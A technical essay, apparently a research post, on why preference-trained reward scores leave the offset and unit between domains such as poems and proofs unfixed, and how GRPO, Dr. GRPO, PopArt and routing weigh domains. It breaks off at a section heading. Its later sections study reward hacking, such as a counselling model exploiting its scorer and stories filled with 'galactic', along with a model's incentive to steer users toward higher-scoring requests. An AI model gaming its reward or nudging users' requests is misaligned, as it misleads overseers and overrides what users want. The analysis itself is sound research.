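When judges split 60 to 40 between two poems, the Bradley-Terry model gives a score gap of 0.41, whatever the reason for the split. The poems may be nearly equal in quality, one may be much better in a way that most judges miss, or the judges may see the difference clearly but want different things from a poem.

Experts agree more in some subjects than in others. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons, each judged by three experts. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. If we assume that all pairs within a subject have the same gap, and that chance agreement is 50%, each expert picks the better report with probability $(1+\sqrt{\kappa})/2$. This gives 85% in law and 79% in the arts, which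 correspond to gaps of 1.77 and 1.36 points. The ratio of the gaps is about 1.3, much smaller than the ratio of 11 in the invented example. We can't tell whether the law reports differed more in quality or the experts saw their differences more clearly.

Agreement on creative writing is not always low. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.548 for judgments of which of two stories was better overall. A table in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives expert kappas of 0.27 to 0.39 for pass-or-fail tests of a story's structure, pacing, characters and other features. The same table gives an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 studies for reviewers of submitted manuscripts. Agreement depends on the question asked and the items judged, as well as on the subject.

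Poetry is an awkward case for anyone who treats agreement as a sign of quality. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) describes an experiment in which non-experts rated poems that the researchers had classed as good or bad based on where they had appeared. The non-experts often rated the good poems lowest and the bad ones highest. In Xing's model, inattention alone can't explain this reversal, because low attention only pulls choices towards 50-50. The raters would also need a default preference, such as a liking for the familiar. Non-experts may instead have different tastes from editors, in which case "good" and "bad" are only the editors' labels.

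Researchers need evidence beyond the choices themselves to separate these explanations. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse-tracking to record how annotators read during a preference task. Researchers could at least use such records to check whether a judge had read the decisive line. The annotators' choices matched the original labels only 59% of the time, close to the split over A and B. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced most disagreements between annotators to causes such as vague prompts and response style, rather than simple noise. A request for a poem about snow is a vague prompt because it leaves nearly everything open.

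### Pooling different tastes

Suppose 60 of 100 readers prefer A to B by 1 point each on some true scale of benefit, and the other 40 prefer B by 10 points each. The average benefit is 3.4 points higher for B. But preference data contain only the votes, so A gets the higher score, again by 0.41.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the scores mean in such cases. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the judge's taste. They prove that if all pairs are equally likely to be compared, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of being preferred to the other responses. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their positions on each ballot.

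A Borda count can rank one poem above another that most readers prefer. If we add a third poem, E, which the 60 readers rank last and the 40 readers rank between B and A, then A beats each of the other poems 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats E every time, for an average of 70%. The fitted scores put B about 0.3 above A, although no reader has changed their mind about either poem. When readers' tastes differ, the measured gap between two poems depends on which other poems are in the dataset.

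Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the count ignores how strongly a judge prefers a response. A response's score from each judge is in effect the share of responses that the judge ranks below it. If a judge ranks B first, B gets the same score from that judge whether it is slightly better than the rest or life-changing. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The model learns from their comparisons to leave the grant out, which badly hurts the few who need it. The researchers add that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

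In milder cases, where hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the fitted scores rank responses by average benefit. This result doesn't cover the sizes of the gaps between scores. In general, it has been proved that no method can recover even the order from comparisons alone.

One proposed remedy gives each response a range of possible scores. A wide range can indicate that a poem is divisive, which helps to distinguish it from a dull one. In one version, the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ depends on the difference between their average scores divided by a measure of their combined spread. But multiplying every average and every spread for poems by ten would change none of the predictions about poems, so the size of a point is still arbitrary.

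### What agreement and strength labels can support

Log-odds are a defensible unit because large defects are usually easier to spot than small ones, and people tend to look harder when they care about the answer. Some evidence links agreement to the size of a difference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated responses separately and also said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. The strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Khorasani and colleagues held back one annotator's choice at a time in a later dataset, HelpSteer3, and looked at cases where the remaining annotators all agreed. The held-back annotator sided with them 96.35% of the time when their preference was weak and 100% when it was strong.

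So stronger preferences go with more agreement. But for a point to be worth the same in both domains, a given improvement would have to produce the same agreement in poems as in proofs, so $\beta$ would have to be equal. Khorasani and colleagues say their test can't distinguish a larger gap from less noise.

Strength labels might avoid this problem if "much better" meant the same amount of improvement everywhere. Khorasani and colleagues prove that known strengths, expressed in true units of reward, can fix a prompt's scale when they don't cancel out around some loop of comparisons. The proof assumes access to the model's exact comparison scores, which real labels don't provide, and real datasets rarely contain the right loops. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, the condition held for 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data and for none of the 6,765 in HelpSteer2.

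Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the labels. The first requires a bigger score gap for a stronger preference, treating the label as a distance. A model trained this way scored 91.5 on RewardBench, the same as one trained without using preference strength. The second gives stronger preferences more weight in training but doesn't require a particular gap, and the resulting model scored 92.7. The labels therefore contain useful information. But RewardBench compares only responses to the same prompt, so neither result shows whether "much better" is the same distance for a poem as for a proof.

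### The smallest noticeable improvement

Some welfare economists have defended a similar unit. Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Psychologists call the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect a *just-noticeable difference*, and they usually set the threshold at 75% correct. In the Bradley-Terry model, 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or a score gap of 1.10 points. Dividing any score gap by 1.10 therefore converts it to Edgeworth's unit. The poems are 0.37 just-noticeable differences apart, and the proofs are 4.2 apart.

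Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, give the idea a modern foundation. They assume that when a change affects only one person, society should prefer it exactly when that person does, and should be indifferent if the person can't tell the difference. Under some technical conditions, social welfare is then a sum of individual utilities, each divided by that person's just-noticeable difference. The exact sum holds for alternatives a whole number of noticeable steps apart. The rule fits many moral intuitions. For example, a disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from a parking space, while a healthy driver may not, so the nearer space should go to the disabled driver.

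They also give a counterexample. A connoisseur can taste many steps in quality between a fine wine and an ordinary one, while a layperson can taste none, so the rule gives the fine bottle to the connoisseur. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the layperson could learn, and that a model with several periods might give the layperson some of the fine wine now so that they can enjoy it later. A reward model has the same problem if its judges have more training in proofs than in poems, because it would give more points for improvements the judges have learned to notice.

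Applying the economists' argument to rewards would require three further assumptions. First, a split among annotators would have to show how hard it is for one person to notice a difference. A just-noticeable difference describes the limits of one person's perception, but most preference datasets pool people who each judge a pair once. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each annotator's choice is fixed and the randomness comes from differences between annotators, so the poems may split annotators 60-40 even if nobody found them hard to tell apart. Second, the judge would have to stand in for the person who benefits. They are the same person in Argenziano and Gilboa's theory, but a false step that a paid annotator misses can still harm an engineer who relies on the proof. Third, the smallest noticeable improvement in a poem would have to be worth as much as the smallest noticeable improvement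 in a proof. Edgeworth asserted this for all pleasures, but it is an ethical premise that collecting more comparisons cannot establish.

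## When does training need to compare poems with proofs?

Preference data don't determine the offset or the unit between poems and proofs, but there is a simple argument that training needs neither. The user's prompt determines whether the policy writes a poem or a proof, so training only has to improve the policy at each task, without comparing good poems with good proofs.

The argument holds for the offset as long as each conversation ends after one response, but not once the model can influence what the user asks for next. It fails for the unit in both cases.

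### The same data for different uses

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when ambiguity in a reward does harm. A source of data sorts reward functions into groups whose members no amount of data from that source can tell apart. The data are good enough for a particular use of the reward if, within each group, all the reward functions lead to the same result.

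In the invented example, two sets of scores fit the judges' choices equally well, one with poems near 0 and one with poems near 10. Both sets rank A above B, so the data are enough to choose the better poem. But the best of the four responses is C under the first set and A under the second, so the data are not enough to choose an overall winner.

### The best policy for each prompt

Direct preference optimization starts from the policy $\pi^*$ that earns the most reward after the KL penalty. It multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same formula for training with a separate reward model. To see why no policy $\pi$ does better, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

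$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

Since $Z(x)$ absorbs any offset, the user-chooses-the-prompt argument is correct about the offset.

Multiplying every poem's score by 20 changes the best policy, because it has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 20 for poems. In the earlier example with only two possible poems and $\beta = 1$, the best policy's chance of writing A rises from 60% to 99.97%. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching result for a related family of policies, whose training rewards randomness instead of closeness to a reference model. In one-turn tasks, prompt offsets don't change those policies, but a change of unit does.

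### How far each domain moves

A prompt usually has far more than two possible responses. Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Multiplying a normal curve by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives another normal curve with the same spread and a higher mean, $m + s^2/\beta$. The KL divergence between two normal curves with the same spread is the squared distance between their means divided by $2s^2$, so

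$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{(s^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

The mean $m$, which contains the offset, has dropped out. The spread $s$ enters as a square. Take $\beta = 1$, with $s = 0.5$ for poems and $s = 2$ for proofs:

| | Poems | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of reward, $s$ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rise in average reward | 0.25 | 4 |
| KL divergence from the reference model (nats) | 0.125 | 2 |
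| Share of the reference model's responses that the median new response beats | 69% | 98% |

Training moves the model 16 times as far on proofs as on poems, measured by divergence, although both domains have the same penalty coefficient. If the fourfold difference in the spread of scores exists only because the judges are better at telling proofs apart, then poetry gets much less training for a reason unrelated to poetry.

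The best policy in effect divides a total of 2.125 nats unequally between the two prompts. An equal division would raise the rewards by about 3.6 points in total instead of 4.25. The unequal division is better only if a point on a poem is worth as much as a point on a proof.

Rewards from a verifier aren't normally distributed, but the formula is still a fair approximation. If half of the reference model's answers pass, a reward of 1 or 0 has a standard deviation of 0.5, and at $\beta = 1$ the exact divergence is 0.11 nats. That is the largest standard deviation a pass-or-fail reward can have, while Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit. In a real system, the proofs scored by a verifier might therefore be the answers that training barely changes.

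One way to remove the difference is to convert rewards to ranks. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) replaces each response's reward with the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. If there are no ties, the new rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, whatever the original offset and unit. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy then moves about 1.3 nats from the reference model on every prompt. The conversion still sets an exchange rate between poems and proofs, because it treats beating 90% of the reference model's poems as worth exactly as much as beating 90% of its proofs, even if all the poems are nearly identical in quality.

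Some developers leave out the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0$, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and neither the offset nor the unit affects which response that is. But no real run reaches that policy, and the unit influences how far training has progressed in each domain when it stops. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models for 60 rounds with $\beta = 0$. When they mixed maths prompts scored by a verifier with chat prompts scored by a reward model, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two scales closer together.

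### One set of parameters

In the calculation so far, the policy can change its poems without changing its proofs. But a language model uses the same parameters for both, so a change that improves one can affect the other.

As an extreme case, suppose that A is more ornate than B, C is plainer than D, and the policy has only one setting, which controls how often it writes in an ornate style. Half the prompts ask for the poem and half for the proof. The reference model is ornate half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The ornate style raises the score by 0.41 points on poems and lowers it by 4.60 on proofs, so the best policy uses it only 11% of the time, and most readers get the poem they like less. If we multiply the poem scores by 20, the best policy is ornate 85% of the time, and most proofs are in the lower-scoring style. The offset still has no effect, but the unit now determines whether the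 policy favors the better style for poems or the better style for proofs.

A large model can learn to write both ornate poems and plain proofs, so its domains conflict much less than this, but they still share each update. The update is an average over responses. Each response contributes its advantage multiplied by the *gradient* of its log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the response's probability fastest. Multiplying the poem rewards by 20 makes the poems' contribution 20 times as large, unless the training method rescales it.

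Giving both domains the same unit would not guarantee them equal influence either. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three models on equal shares of programming, a number puzzle, competition maths and financial questions, and in separate runs on three maths datasets of different difficulty. Their method already normalized advantages, but the squared length of the gradient was still up to 15 times as large for programming as for competition maths, and up to 33 times as large for simple arithmetic as for the harder maths. They compare the 33-fold difference to giving arithmetic a learning rate 5.7 times as high (the square root of 33).

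Large gradients do not reliably mark the tasks with most to gain. In the run with the 15-fold gap, programming had one of the smallest improvements in reward, and arithmetic had stopped improving much by the middle of training. Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were large, and average test accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, in the worst case from 69.7% to 66.0%. Larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task, but neither the size of the advantages nor the length of the prompts or responses explained the gaps between tasks. So the part of the update that does not depend on reward also differs between tasks. Whether a large gradient in one task harms another depends on its direction as well as its size.

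### What each use requires

Developers also use reward scores outside the policy update. The table shows which uses give a different result if only one domain's offset or unit changes.

| Use | Does the offset matter? | Does the unit matter? | What the scores must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of $n$ responses to one prompt | No | No | The order of those responses |
| Policy gradient with a baseline for each prompt | No | Yes | The relative size of gains in different domains |
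| Filtering a pooled dataset by score | Yes | Yes | A single ranking of poems and proofs |
| Routing prompts and allocating compute by expected gain | No | Yes | The relative size of gains in different domains |
| Training on conversations that the model can steer | Yes | Yes | How much one kind of request is worth compared with another |
| Training agents that choose their own tasks | Yes | Yes | How much one kind of task is worth compared with another |

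A baseline removes the offset because the average reward for a prompt contains the same constant as each individual reward. Even without a baseline, the constant would cancel on average, since the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so the policy cannot make every response more probable. But it would add a lot of noise in a small sample. If the poems' rewards were near 10 and there were no baseline, an update would raise the probability of whichever poem the policy wrote, including the worse one. Yin and colleagues sample only one response to each prompt and train a second network to predict its reward, so their baseline removes an offset only as well as that network predicts the offset.

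Filtering is different because responses to different prompts compete for the same places. Suppose a developer wants to keep the best two of A, B, C and D for a later round of training. If the poems score near 0, the filter keeps C and A. If they score near 10, it keeps both poems and discards the better proof. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that the standard same-prompt tests of reward models cannot detect this.

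### Routing by expected reward

A company with several language models may want to send each prompt to the cheapest one that will handle it well. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, do this with reward scores. They took 4,000 prompts in coding, maths, instruction following and general chat, sampled 32 responses to each prompt from each of five models, and averaged the rewards. They used half of the prompts to fit a simple linear formula for each model, which predicts its average reward from a numerical representation of the prompt. The router then picks the model $i$ with the highest value of

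$$\text{predicted reward}_i(x) - \lambda \times \text{cost}_i,$$

where $\lambda$ converts cost into points of reward.

All five models answer the same prompt, so any offset for that prompt cancels, but the unit of reward still matters. Suppose the large model's extra cost over the small one converts to one point of reward, and using it raises the expected reward by 0.3 points on a poem and 1.5 on a proof. The router sends the poem to the small model and the proof to the large one. If we multiply the poem scores by 20, the poem's gain becomes 6 points and both prompts go to the large model. The unit also matters when a developer divides a fixed budget of extra attempts between prompts according to how much reward each attempt should add.

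Some routers try a cheap model first and move on to a better one only if the score is too low. If they use one cut-off for every prompt, the scores for poems and proofs also need a shared zero. If the poems scored near 10 and the cut-off were 4, every poem would pass at the first attempt, however bad it was.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues did not expect the predictions to work, because the average reward for a prompt includes an offset that the training data do not determine, so it could be unpredictable. But with one reward model, the formulas explained 46% to 59% of the variation in average reward on new prompts, depending on the language model. With another, they explained 22% to 44%. The fit was weaker within categories, and with a third reward model the predictions for maths were mostly no better than guessing the category's average. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that a reward model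 trained on many prompts, with few responses to each, may learn a single scale because this helps it generalize.

A predictable offset may still be wrong. A reward model that gave every poem 10 extra points would have a predictable offset, since a simple formula can recognize a request for a poem. The results are evidence that reward models give similar prompts similar offsets, but they don't show whether a score of zero means the same thing for a poem as for a proof.

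### When the model influences the next request

In a longer conversation, the model's replies influence what the user asks for next. A tutor that ends a reply with "Would you like to see why this is true?" makes a request for a proof more likely. The argument that the user chooses the prompt assumes that the model has no such influence.

Suppose a user opens with a general question, and the policy can give either of two equally good replies, which the reference model gives equally often. One leads the user to ask next for a proof 70% of the time and a poem 30% of the time, and the other reverses these percentages. The training method adds up the rewards over both turns, so the better first reply depends on how much reward the policy can get from each kind of request. The most it can get from prompt $x$, after subtracting the KL penalty, is $\beta \log Z(x)$, as derived above. This term, which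 cancels when training stops after one response, contains the offset.

If $\beta = 1$ and A, B, C and D are the only poems and proofs, the three sets of scores from earlier give very different policies. In the bridged scores, a comparison between A and C fixes the offset. The last row shows an agent that does one task and chooses whether to write a poem or a proof, when the reference model chooses each half the time.

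| | Poems near 0 | Poems near 10 | Bridged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a request for a poem | 0.22 | 10.22 | 3.57 |
| Value of a request for a proof | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| How often the policy gives the reply that leads to proofs | 81% | 7% | 53% |
| How often the agent picks the proof | 98% | 0.2% | 59% |

The first two sets of scores fit the judges' same-prompt choices equally well, but a model trained on one pushes users towards proofs and a model trained on the other pushes them towards poetry.

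Skalse and colleagues prove that the policies they study do not change under *potential shaping*, which adds a function of the next state to the reward and subtracts the same function of the current state. (If later rewards are discounted, the next-state term is discounted too.) Over a conversation these terms cancel, leaving only a constant that depends on the opening prompt. If the conversation ends after one response, shaping just adds a fixed offset for each prompt. A bonus for every turn spent on poetry has no matching subtraction, so it adds up over the conversation and rewards the policy for keeping the user on poems.

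A baseline for the opening prompt doesn't solve this either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a counselling model on conversations with a simulated patient. The model writes up to four replies, a reward model scores each one, and the average is the conversation's reward. The method then compares conversations that began the same way, which removes anything they all share. But those conversations can end up on different topics, and any difference between the topics' offsets stays in the comparison.

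Even a correct offset between poem and proof scores would not make it acceptable for a model to steer users. If proofs were slightly more valuable than poems, as in the bridged scores, a user who wanted a poem could still reasonably object to a model nudging them towards a proof. Scoring each reply on its own avoids this problem, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* notes that developers typically train that way.

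### Has anyone observed it?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the general form of the problem, in which a learning system can do better by changing its own future inputs. Its main example is a news recommender that earns a higher accuracy score by making its users more predictable. The paper calls an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the training method would eventually teach it, and *pursued* if the system does it.

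Krueger and colleagues tested this on small artificial problems. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Training counts only the immediate reward, so the agent should defect every time, but cooperating would improve its later rewards. Under ordinary training methods, this incentive mostly stayed hidden. They then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Some agents now learned to cooperate, because selection depended on longer-term results. In a simulated news service, adding population-based training made users' interests drift sooner and further. By the same reasoning, a developer who trains a model on single replies but picks the version that scores best over whole conversations could reveal an incentive to steer.

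Language models do exploit the opportunities for reward that longer interactions offer. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards while its real competence fell. In the counselling experiment, the reward model's scores kept rising after an independent measure of quality had begun to decline, much as in single-reply training. The trained model picked up habits such as asking several questions at once. These problems come from flaws in how the scorer or the simulated user responds to particular behaviour, and they would arise even if every domain had the correct offset.

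The same paper describes a model trained to write stories, one per prompt. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Stories for the same prompt share an offset, so an offset can't have caused this. But the result shows how far a policy will shift its subject matter when one subject scores better and the prompt allows it.

Models also have consistent preferences between tasks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them choose one and start on it. Nearly all the models favoured questions like those they write about when left to themselves, and they preferred explaining concepts to recommending products. In job-related tasks they generally preferred technical work to real estate. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction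 in two models' internal activity that predicts which task they will choose. Changing the activity along that direction changes which task the model completes.

Wang and colleagues warn that such preferences could lead models to steer conversations, but they do not trace the preferences to reward scores. They had no access to the models before post-training, so they couldn't tell which stage produced the preferences. The models' liking for coding tasks is consistent with the heavy use of coding rewards, but their reluctance to do tedious work is harder to explain by rewards, since training often rewards such work.

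Even a real incentive might have no effect. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports experiments on whether agents learn to abandon an action that has stopped working. When switching was rare in the model's earlier training data, reinforcement learning made it even rarer. A policy that almost never suggests a change of subject would likewise have few chances to learn that suggesting one earns more reward.

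The mathematics therefore implies an incentive to move towards the domain with the higher offset, and simple learners have pursued similar incentives. None of these experiments shows a language model moving towards a domain because of an offset. A direct test would train two copies of a model on long conversations, add 10 points to the reward for every poem for one copy only, and count how often each copy brings up poetry.

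## How do training methods weigh one domain against another?

Preference data don't fix the unit of reward in either domain, but training on both poems and proofs still requires weighting a gain in one against a gain in the other, because both update the same parameters. This relative weight is the *exchange rate* between the two domains. Developers may never state it, but they set it through how they compute advantages and how many prompts of each kind they use.

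Suppose a share $s_d$ of the prompts comes from domain $d$, and the method computes each advantage there as $c_d\,(r-b)$, where $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline for the prompt and $c_d$ is a multiplier. Write $J_d$ for the policy's average reward in the domain. On average, the update points in the direction

$$\sum_d s_d\, c_d\, \nabla J_d,$$

where $\nabla J_d$ is the gradient of $J_d$. This is the direction we would get by maximizing a weighted sum of the domain averages with weights $s_d c_d$. One more point of average reward on poems therefore counts as much as $(s_{\text{poem}}c_{\text{poem}})/(s_{\text{proof}}c_{\text{proof}})$ points on proofs.

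### Multipliers for a whole batch

A hypothetical batch has one proof prompt and one poem prompt, with four responses to each. A verifier scores the proofs 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a reward model scores the poems 7.1, 7.0, 6.9 and 7.0.

The simplest method only subtracts each prompt's average. A correct proof gets an advantage of 0.5, a wrong one gets −0.5, and the poems get 0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0. The multiplier is 1 in both domains, so one point from the reward model counts as much as the difference between a wrong proof and a right one. Subtraction removes any constant offset but doesn't change the units, and the reward model's unit has no fixed relation to the verifier's. A developer can choose a divisor by hand, as Yin and colleagues did when they divided their reward model's scores by 20. With equal numbers of prompts, 20 points of chat reward then count as much as one correct maths answer.

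Many reinforcement learning systems also divide every advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes as a common trick. In the example, this standard deviation is 0.36, so a correct proof gets 1.40 and the best poem gets 0.28. The ratio is still five to one because every response is divided by the same number. Batch-wide normalization cancels a change of scale only if it applies to every domain. If we multiply only the poem scores by 20, the best poem gets 1.89 and a correct proof drops to 0.47, although the proofs and their rewards haven't changed.

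### Lessons from Atari

Researchers who train one agent on many video games have the same difficulty, since some games award one point at a time and others award thousands. An early solution was *reward clipping*, which limits every reward to between −1 and 1. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, point out that this changes the goal, because if no reward is negative, the agent learns to score often instead of scoring highly. Clipping is also sensitive to offsets, meaning that adding a constant to every reward can change how they are clipped. And it treats all rewards beyond the limit as equal, so all four poems in the example would get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

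PopArt, the method that Hessel and colleagues adapted to many tasks, keeps a running mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$ for each task. In a setting with one reward per response, its advantage would be

$$A = \frac{r-\mu_d}{\sigma_d} - n(x),$$

where $n(x)$ is a second network's prediction of the normalized reward for prompt $x$. The multiplier is $1/\sigma_d$, so a gain of one standard deviation counts the same in every domain, and neither the offset nor the unit of a whole domain matters.

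Hessel and colleagues trained single agents on 57 Atari games and rescaled each game's score so that random play was 0% and a human player was 100%. PopArt raised the agent's median score from 0.3% to 107.0% with unclipped rewards, and from 59.7% to 110.7% with clipped rewards. Poorly scaled rewards can evidently ruin training on a mix of tasks. But a median of human-normalized scores counts every game equally, so it favours a method whose stated aim is for all tasks to have a similar impact. Nobody has defined 0% and 100% for poems in a way that would make their scores comparable with those for proofs.

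With language-model rewards, PopArt also makes arbitrary offsets between prompts matter again. Suppose half the poem prompts have scores near 7 and the other half near 17, only because their offsets differ. The standard deviation for poetry is then about 5, even if responses to the same prompt differ by a tenth of a point. The offsets no longer affect which poem is rated better, but they shrink every poem's advantage, which lowers poetry's weight relative to proofs.

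### Dividing by the spread of one group

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) avoids this by using a separate mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each prompt's group of responses:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls GRPO the workhorse of current training with verifiers. Under GRPO, adding a constant to all of one prompt's rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves that prompt's advantages unchanged. GRPO is therefore unaffected by the two ambiguities in preference data, the offset and scale of the rewards, even when they differ from prompt to prompt.

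It achieves this by removing the size of the differences between rewards. The proofs have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The poems have a mean of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 0.071, so theirs are 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. The best poem gets a larger advantage than a correct proof, although its lead of 0.1 points may be only noise in the reward model. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies differences by 2 for the proofs and 14.1 for the poems, so 0.14 points on a poem count as much as turning a wrong proof into a right one. The squared advantages add up to 4 in both groups because they always add up to the number of responses, unless all the rewards are equal.

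With pass-or-fail rewards, the multiplier depends on how often the model succeeds. If a fraction $p$ of the responses pass, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a correct answer's advantage is

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

When a fraction $p$ of the responses to a problem are correct, each wrong response gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A correct response gets an advantage of 3 if one in ten is correct, and 1/3 if nine in ten are. Correct answers to two maths problems can therefore get different advantages, even with the same verifier.

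Bay and Yearick, building on earlier work, write that for very large groups, GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on a problem. The slope of this function, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. A percentage point of improvement on a problem the model solves 1% of the time therefore counts about five times as much as a point on a problem it solves half the time.

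Problems the model solves about half the time still produce the largest updates. Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update for a prompt is $\sigma$ times the difference between the average gradient of the correct responses and that of the incorrect ones. Without the division by $\sigma$, the factor would be $\sigma^2$. For the same difference in gradients, a prompt with a 10% success rate moves the model 60% as far as one with a 50% success rate under GRPO, and 36% as far without the division. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, the division raises the share of gradient weight on prompts with very high or very low success rates from 13.9% to 24.7%.

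### Groups that contribute nothing

If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the prompt has no effect on the update. With $G$ responses, each correct with probability $p$ and otherwise wrong, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick put the average of this probability over Big-Math at 44% for groups of eight.

This matters more when the scorers differ. A reward model returns decimals that almost never tie, so nearly every poem group contributes, however similar the poems are. But if the model solves each proof problem 5% of the time, 66% of the proof groups contain eight failures and contribute nothing. A batch with equal numbers of poem and proof prompts has about three times as many contributing poem groups as proof groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards the groups that contribute nothing and samples more prompts to replace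 them. If the replacements come from the same mixture, about three-quarters of the final batch will be poems.

An experiment on training with verifiers suggests that how often prompts contribute to updates can matter more than how their contributions are rescaled. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that its harder prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. When the harder prompts contributed, their average multiplier was only about 17% larger (2.84 compared with 2.43).

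### Leaving the division out

Liu, Chen and colleagues call the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a "question-level difficulty bias", and they remove it by dropping the standard deviation. Their method, Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", uses

$$A_i = r_i - \mu.$$

They tested it on maths questions with a single verifier that gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The argument for it is strong in that setting, because a correct answer is worth the same on every question and the average reward is the model's accuracy.

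The argument for Dr. GRPO is weaker when there are several kinds of scorer. Dr. GRPO optimizes the average reward, but an average of verifier passes and reward-model points has no clear meaning until someone decides how many points equal one pass. In the example, the advantages are 0.5 for a correct proof and 0.1 for the best poem. If we multiply the poem scores by 20, the best poem's advantage becomes 2.0, four times that of a correct proof. GRPO removes the effect of such arbitrary units in a mixed run, but it also removes real differences in size, which Dr. GRPO keeps.

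The two methods also treat length differently. GRPO averages the update over the tokens (the pieces of text that the model writes one at a time) in each response. Liu, Chen and colleagues object that this gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so they divide by a constant instead. In a mixed run, dividing by a constant shifts weight towards domains with long responses. A 4,000-token proof contributes 40 times as many terms to the update as a 100-token poem, though its influence need not be 40 times as large because the terms partly cancel. GRPO's averaging would compensate for the difference in the number of terms.

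| Method | Multiplier | Changes to one whole domain that have no effect | What counts as equal, for the same number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting each prompt's mean (Dr. GRPO) | 1 | Offset | One point in each domain |
| Dividing the poem scores by $k$ | $1/k$ for poems | Offset | $k$ points on poems and one on proofs |
| Clipping at −1 and 1 | Not constant | Neither, in general | Any two rewards beyond the same limit |
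| Batch-wide normalization | $1/\sigma$ of the batch | Offset | One point in each domain |
| PopArt | $1/\sigma$ of the domain | Offset and unit | One standard deviation of each domain's rewards |
| GRPO | $1/\sigma$ of the prompt's group | Offset and unit | One standard deviation of each group's rewards |

The row for batch-wide normalization assumes that the method first subtracts each prompt's mean.

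### The number of prompts is a weight too

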